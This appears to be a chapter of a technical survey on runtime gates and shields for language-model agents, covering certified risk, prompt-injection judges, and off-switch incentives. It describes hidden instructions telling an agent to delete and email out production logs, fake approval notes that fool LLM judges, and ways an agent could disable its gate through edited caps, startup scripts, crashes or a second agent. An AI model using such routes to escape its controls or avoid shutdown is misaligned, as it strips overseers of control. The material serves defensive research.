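The second environment was a simulated file system with a protected production directory. The agent had to wait for confirmation before changing a production file. It could cause harm by giving itself write access too early and then writing or deleting, or by deleting a file elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never did either.

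| Shield built from these logs | Certified risk | Risk with an adversarial controller | State-action pairs forbidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3 |
| Plug-in estimate, which treats logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Certificate for the scripted agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| Baheri and Wei | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2 |

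The plug-in estimate gave the hazards zero probability because they had never occurred, so it permitted everything. The adversary caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The certificate may have been correct for the scripted agent, but it offered no protection once another controller took over.

Baheri and Wei's certificate of 0.00 probably comes more from the engineers' lists than from the logs. With 4,000 outcomes per action, β/2 is at least 2%, so any permitted call with harm among its listed outcomes would normally have raised the bound noticeably. The shield almost certainly removed every such call that a controller could reach. The logs allowed the shield to keep the other actions, but its safety depends on whether the lists are complete.

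### Language models behind the shield

The same shield then supervised seven controllers without refitting: the scripted agent and three sizes of Qwen2.5 model, with each model run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the scripted agent and the models at their less random setting.

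| Controller | Unsafe without shield (%) | Unsafe with shield (%) | Success without shield (%) | Success with shield (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 78.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |

Without the shield, the worst of the seven controllers caused harm in 84.7% of episodes. It was one of the two smaller models at the more random setting. With the shield, no harm occurred in any of the 1,050 episodes. At 95% confidence, each controller's unsafe rate is therefore at most 2%, and their average is at most 0.29%.

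The 3B model tended to give itself write access before getting confirmation. It succeeded more often with the shield because, when the shield blocked that call and the software prompted it again, the model went back for the confirmation. The software ended the task only after a fourth consecutive refusal. The 1.5B model always opened with the same forbidden call and never completed the task, but it always halted safely.

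These models date from September 2024 and are small even for that time. The theorem also covers much more capable models, as long as they can act only through the listed calls. But a more capable model is more likely to find a call with an effect that nobody listed. These tests could not reveal such an effect, because Baheri and Wei wrote both environments and knew every possible outcome in advance. The hidden instructions also changed only what the agent tried to do. An attacker who changed how the tools behaved could make the logged probabilities wrong.

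*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from a particular agent instead of the worst possible one. It also reduces the state to yes/no facts and counts transitions in logs, but its model includes how the agent tends to behave. For example, the model might record that a household robot in the kitchen turns on the stove in 31 of 184 cases. The monitor intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls too low. In simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved about 80% of its task completions. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but preserved fewer completions. Such a prediction can be much less pessimistic than a worst-case bound, but it may be wrong as soon as the operator changes the agent's underlying model.

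### Testing the Markov assumption

Logs can provide evidence against the Markov assumption. Baheri and Wei take all cases with the same current state and action, and check whether the next state also depends on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of 160 state-action pairs in the grid or 15 in the file system. When they deleted the predicate that recorded confirmation, the test detected dependence in four of seven pairs.

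A test without rejections does not confirm the assumption, because it covers only the states and actions that appear often enough in the logs and would miss a dependence on something ten steps earlier. When Baheri and Wei also included the previous action, no pair in the grid had enough data to test. If engineers add a predicate because the test failed, they need fresh logs for the certificate, because its proof assumes that the predicates were chosen without using the same data.

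The theory does allow for a limited violation. Suppose that, for any two histories with the same current facts, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities add up to at most η. Up to η/2 of the probability can then move towards harm at each call, so the bound rises by at most

Tη/2

over T calls. For the payment agent, with T = 10 and η = 0.01, this adds up to 5 percentage points to the 15.6%.

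But η is hard to measure. The largest difference in the grid was 0.14, which could easily be chance, since randomly shuffled data gave similar values. With T = 16, an η of 0.14 would add 1.12 to the bound, more than the highest possible probability. The data therefore neither show a violation nor rule out one large enough to make the bound useless. The file-system certificate is probably less sensitive. If the outcome lists are correct for every history and no permitted sequence of calls can lead to harm, changing the probabilities makes no difference.

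### Rules without probabilities

Other shields for language-model agents enforce written rules instead of using probabilities. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a company manual into formal rules, then solves a game like the one for the water tank. For example, a travel-booking agent must check the distance before it books, and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. The shield tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. It also suggests a useful next step and prevents the agent from finishing while a booking is outstanding.

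In tests across eight domains, small open-weight models with this shield followed the manuals better than commercial models without it. However, Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation process does not prove that the formal rules match the manual. A language model also converts some tool results into facts during the task, and it can make mistakes.

In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people write the rules by hand. Under the paper's method, called *proof-constrained action*, the agent submits each action in a fixed format, and a logic solver checks whether the action's result is consistent with the rules. One test has a daily transfer limit of 500, which only a user with sufficient privileges may change. Because the state includes the running total, the solver blocks attempts to split a large transfer into small ones. A check that looked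 at each transfer separately usually missed such attempts. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 15 seconds for a language model acting as judge, and made no errors in the small set of cases tested.

The proof by Wu and colleagues assumes that an action's formal description captures all its effects, and that the agent cannot alter the rules or bypass the solver. It also assumes that nothing changes when the solver blocks an action, which is true of their transfer test but not of every system. The solver checks only whether the next state is acceptable, so it enforces the constraint set but does not compute a safe set inside it. Wu and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent breaks none of the written rules.

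## What a gate cannot enforce

No gate can enforce certain rules, however carefully people write them. Ray works out which ones, using the email and payments assistant with three rules:

- Never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never send a recipient more than the daily cap.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

A program can check the cap with counters, and revocation with a single yes/no variable. The rule on personal data depends on what a text means, so a classifier or language model has to apply it. Ray calls this component a *judge*. A judge can be wrong, but we assume for now that it never is.

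### What a perfect gate can enforce

Ray requires a gate to be *sound* and *transparent*. A gate is sound if the calls that run never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if, when the agent's proposals comply with the rule, the gate passes all of them unchanged. Transparency rules out a gate that blocks everything.

Ray proves that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a *safety property* and the gate has enough memory to recognize acceptable histories. A rule is a safety property if every violation occurs at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. For the cap, that point is the payment that would exceed it, which the gate detects and blocks. The acceptable histories then form a safe set, and blocking always keeps the system inside it because Ray's model includes only the effects of the agent's own calls. The model leaves out, for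 example, a subscription that renews by itself.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long the user has waited, the confirmation may still come. If the gate blocks a payment the agent proposes, it may interfere with a compliant history, because the confirmation might have come next. If the gate allows the payment and the confirmation never comes, the agent has broken the rule and the money is gone. Ray shows that the gate cannot avoid this problem by choosing at random or by substituting another action.

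An older kind of monitor, the *edit automaton*, can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works only if the confirmation does not depend on the payment, so it fails when the supplier has to confirm receiving the money.

Changing the rule is often better. "No new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property that the gate can enforce with one yes/no variable, so at most one payment is unconfirmed at any time. The gate cannot enforce a deadline such as "Every payment is confirmed within 24 hours". This rule has a definite moment of violation, but the gate cannot make the supplier reply or stop time from passing. In supervisory control, the passing of time is an uncontrollable event.

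Sending blocked calls to a person does not make more rules enforceable either. Ray shows this for a person who always chooses an acceptable action, but does not prove anything about a person who makes mistakes.

### A judge that makes mistakes

A fallible judge gives each call a risk score, and the gate blocks calls that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless calls. One of Ray's simulated judges gives normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for harmless calls and 2.5 for violations. For this judge, the trade-off is as follows.

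| Violations missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 72% |

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule that uses the same information can do better, so adding a second rule on top of the score doesn't help, although a judge with better information may. Long tasks make the choice harder. If any of 20 calls could be a violation and the total risk must stay below 10%, the gate can miss at most 0.5% of violations per call. This judge would then block 53% of harmless calls.

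For real judges, Ray sets the threshold by conformal calibration on known violations. A target miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 examples. With fewer, the method can guarantee the target only by blocking everything. Ray's main data come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. AgentDojo supplied only 35 violations, and half of them went to calibration. That was too few for a 5% target, so the gate blocked everything for all 23 judges tested. At a 10% target, the gate with Gemma 2 9B as judge missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

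Another experiment isolates the effect of knowing where an instruction came from. Ray made 123 pairs in which the two calls were identical, but one was prompted by the user and the other by untrusted tool output. A judge given only the call can do no better than chance. When the judges were also given the source, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

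An attacker can also change what the judge reads. Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. If an attack can raise the miss rate by η per call, the guaranteed limit on risk over H calls rises by Hη. With η = 20%, five calls raise the limit by 100 percentage points, so it no longer guarantees anything. This attack does not affect the payment cap or the revocation rule, because their checks do not read the text.

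### When blocking changes the next proposal

The trade-off in the table assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes later. Real agents try something else when a gate blocks them, and Ray proves that data from runs without a gate may then not be enough to predict how well a gate will work.

Two hypothetical assistants each propose two payments per task. The first payment has a 10% chance of being a violation, and the judge's score does not help predict whether it is one. If the first payment goes through, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks the first, assistant A still proposes a harmless second payment, but assistant B proposes a violation half the time.

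To prevent all harm, the gate must block every first payment, which stops an average of 0.9 harmless payments per task. With assistant B, it must also block every second payment, which raises the average to 1.4. The two assistants' logs look the same without a gate, so an operator cannot use them to work out which average to expect. A worst-case certificate, such as the log-based one by Baheri and Wei, can still guarantee safety because it covers every reaction to a block, but it does not show how much useful work the agent will finish.

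Ray therefore reran the same tasks with and without a gate. The agent was Qwen2.5 7B, and each condition had 949 episodes in which an attacker had planted instructions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, high threshold | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. In the office task group, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's improvement was not statistically significant across the task groups.

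Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups in which attacks had sometimes worked, and compared them one by one. In the comparison with the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and five only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as direct evidence that blocking had led the agent to act differently.

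Some of the changes in outcome may be due to chance. On these same 389 episodes, successful attacks fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the second without a gate, and rose from four to nine with the stricter gate. Comparing two ungated runs episode by episode would show how many outcomes change when nothing is blocked. The theorem about ungated data does not depend on this experiment.

### Questions that no program can answer

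Rule writers would like a tool that warns them when a rule can never take effect, perhaps because of a typo. Ray proves that no such tool can work for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any program, so one can write a rule that takes effect exactly when a given program halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to update the counters as calls arrive.

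Ordinary caps and quotas avoid the difficulty because their counters only increase and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Once a total exceeds a $10,000 cap, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves finitely many cases. Each recipient has a separate counter, so analysing one recipient is enough. Ray's proof does not cover rules that subtract refunds, although many such rules are still easy to analyse.

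The problem is harder when an agent submits a whole program and the gate has to decide from the code whether to run it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or refuted.

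Pérez-Acle's theorem shows that if every approval must rest on evidence a machine can check in finite time, no finite rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Unsafe programs can still be identified, because running one long enough reveals the forbidden action, but no amount of running proves that a program will never perform it. For two other requirements, that the output never depends on a secret and that the program eventually answers every request, a rulebook can list neither all the compliant programs nor all the violating ones.

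The proof also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

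A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gate can run the program in a sandbox until the limit. But a gate that is always right must take roughly the whole time limit to judge some programs. A program can simulate the gate's judgement of itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict the gate reaches well before the limit will be wrong for that program.

### Refusing what the gate cannot verify

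A gate can still avoid running unsafe programs by refusing everything it cannot verify. Pérez-Acle shows that a gate can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that is forbidden. The list may include or omit safe programs that the gate isn't required to allow. The verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside an operating system's kernel, works this way, so it rejects some safe programs.

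The share of safe programs that a gate rejects depends on its list of acceptable programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model program with three, four or five states. The simplest list, which includes a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, covered 71.9% of the safe programs with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. More elaborate checks did better on another collection, all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a small language. They correctly determined whether the program was safe in 98.2% of cases and left the rest undecided.

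Randomly generated programs also rarely defeat a longer test. Among 2.2 million of them, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every violation in those whose status Pérez-Acle could determine. An attacker can still defeat this test by writing a program that delays its violation past step 128.

A gate on each call avoids the prediction. If a script has to go through the payment check every time it sends money, nobody needs to know in advance whether it will try to exceed the cap. The theorem matters when the script has its own bank credentials, because the gate can then check only the code and has to predict every payment from it.

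### What a gate can know, and when

Even a decidable question may need information that the gate does not yet have. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single layer of protection can certify an agent's intent, its environment and its physical motion. Their example is a care-home robot that must visit three rooms before 15:00. Before it sets off, a check can compare its plan with the instruction and the house rules. Only current sensor data can show that one room is closed for a clinical procedure, and only a fast controller can react when a resident steps into the corridor.

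One proposal is to use a separate layer for each of the three stages, where each layer relies on the previous layer's guarantee. If each guarantee holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%, even if the failures are related. However, nobody yet has a sound method for estimating these probabilities for language-model agents, whose steps depend on one another.

The paper's title is stronger than its argument supports. In an appendix, Bensalem and colleagues write that they do not consider single-layer certification logically impossible. In their view, a single component that checks at all three stages would contain the three layers implicitly. The argument therefore rules out relying on one check before the robot starts, but it does not determine how engineers should divide up the software. The payment agent may not need three stages, because a gate that runs immediately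 before the transfer can have access to the user's instruction, the current total and the amount together, and nothing is physically moving.

### The gate as part of the state

A proof about a gate usually assumes that the gate is running. We can examine this assumption by adding a variable m to the state that equals 1 while the gate works and 0 otherwise. If a permitted action can change m from 1 to 0, then the set of states where m = 1 is not forward invariant, and every guarantee that depends on the gate lasts only until the agent takes that action.

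Suppose the payment agent may edit files, and one of them contains the $10,000 cap. The agent changes the cap to $1 million and then makes payments that all pass the check. The gate is still running, but it no longer enforces the original cap, so m has to mean that the gate is running with the right rules.

Blocking only the actions that directly disable the gate is not enough. The agent might write a startup script that turns the gate off at the next restart. Writing the script leaves m at 1, but the restart, which the gate cannot prevent, sets it to 0. The elimination procedure for safe sets catches this in its second round, as long as the state records which startup scripts exist. The designer also has to consider that the agent might fill the disk until the gate crashes, or start a second agent whose calls bypass the gate.

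Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach is simpler. If the gate runs on a separate machine that holds the only bank credentials, and no permitted call can change anything on that machine, the agent's actions cannot affect m. The gate may still crash on its own, so payments must fail while it is down. The designer then needs only "working or closed" to be invariant, which is much easier to achieve than a gate that never fails.

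A gate covers only the actions and effects in its designer's model. In tests in 2026, agents reached systems outside the environment that the testers had modelled.

### Does the agent have a reason to interfere?

Researchers have also looked for ways to build agents that have no incentive to disable their controls. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. A robot could learn to disable its stop button for the same reason.

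One remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

The paper uses a small example to show why ordinary reward maximization fails this test. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step. It can earn 1 per step by also using a second state, but a person may force it to take an action there that earns nothing. If each later step counts half as much as the one before, staying is worth 1.8. Using the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions occur there at least half the time. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore avoids the state where people can interrupt it.

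*Q-learning*, a standard learning method, does not have this problem. It estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount. The formula uses the best next action, even if a person forces the agent to take another one. In the example, Q-learning comes to value the move to the second state at 2 and one more step in the first at 1.9, however often people interrupt. A related method called Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple modification fixes this.

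The theorem for Q-learning assumes a correct reward function, a finite number of states and unlimited exploration, and it describes only what happens in the limit. The agent must also ignore some interruptions while it learns, to leave room for exploration. Under one schedule in the paper, it could still ignore one button press in ten after 100 visits to a state, and one in 100 after 10,000.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other. Permanently breaking the stop button violates this assumption, because the agent can never return to a state with a working button. Orseau and Armstrong extend safe interruptibility to environments without this restriction, but only for an idealized agent that no computer could run. An agent that acts as though nobody will press the button also has no reason to protect it, so it may break the button if the button is in the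 way of a box.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead gives the robot a reason to keep its off switch. The robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide. The human knows U, the value of the action to them, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game in which Nature first draws U at random.

If the human always decides correctly, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot can get by deciding alone. Suppose U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 6 on average, because the human stops every bad action.

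The advantage of letting the human decide depends on a reasonably reliable human and an uncertain robot. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, letting the human decide is worth 6 − 10e, and the robot does better by acting alone once e exceeds 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to 5%. A robot that is very confident, rightly or wrongly, may therefore have a reason to bypass a human who is usually right.

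The game also assumes that the robot wants whatever the human wants and is unsure only about what that is. It does not show how to train such a robot or check that a trained one has this goal and a realistic degree of doubt. The assumption is false for the payment agent that learns never to ask because its reward is the number of completed payments.
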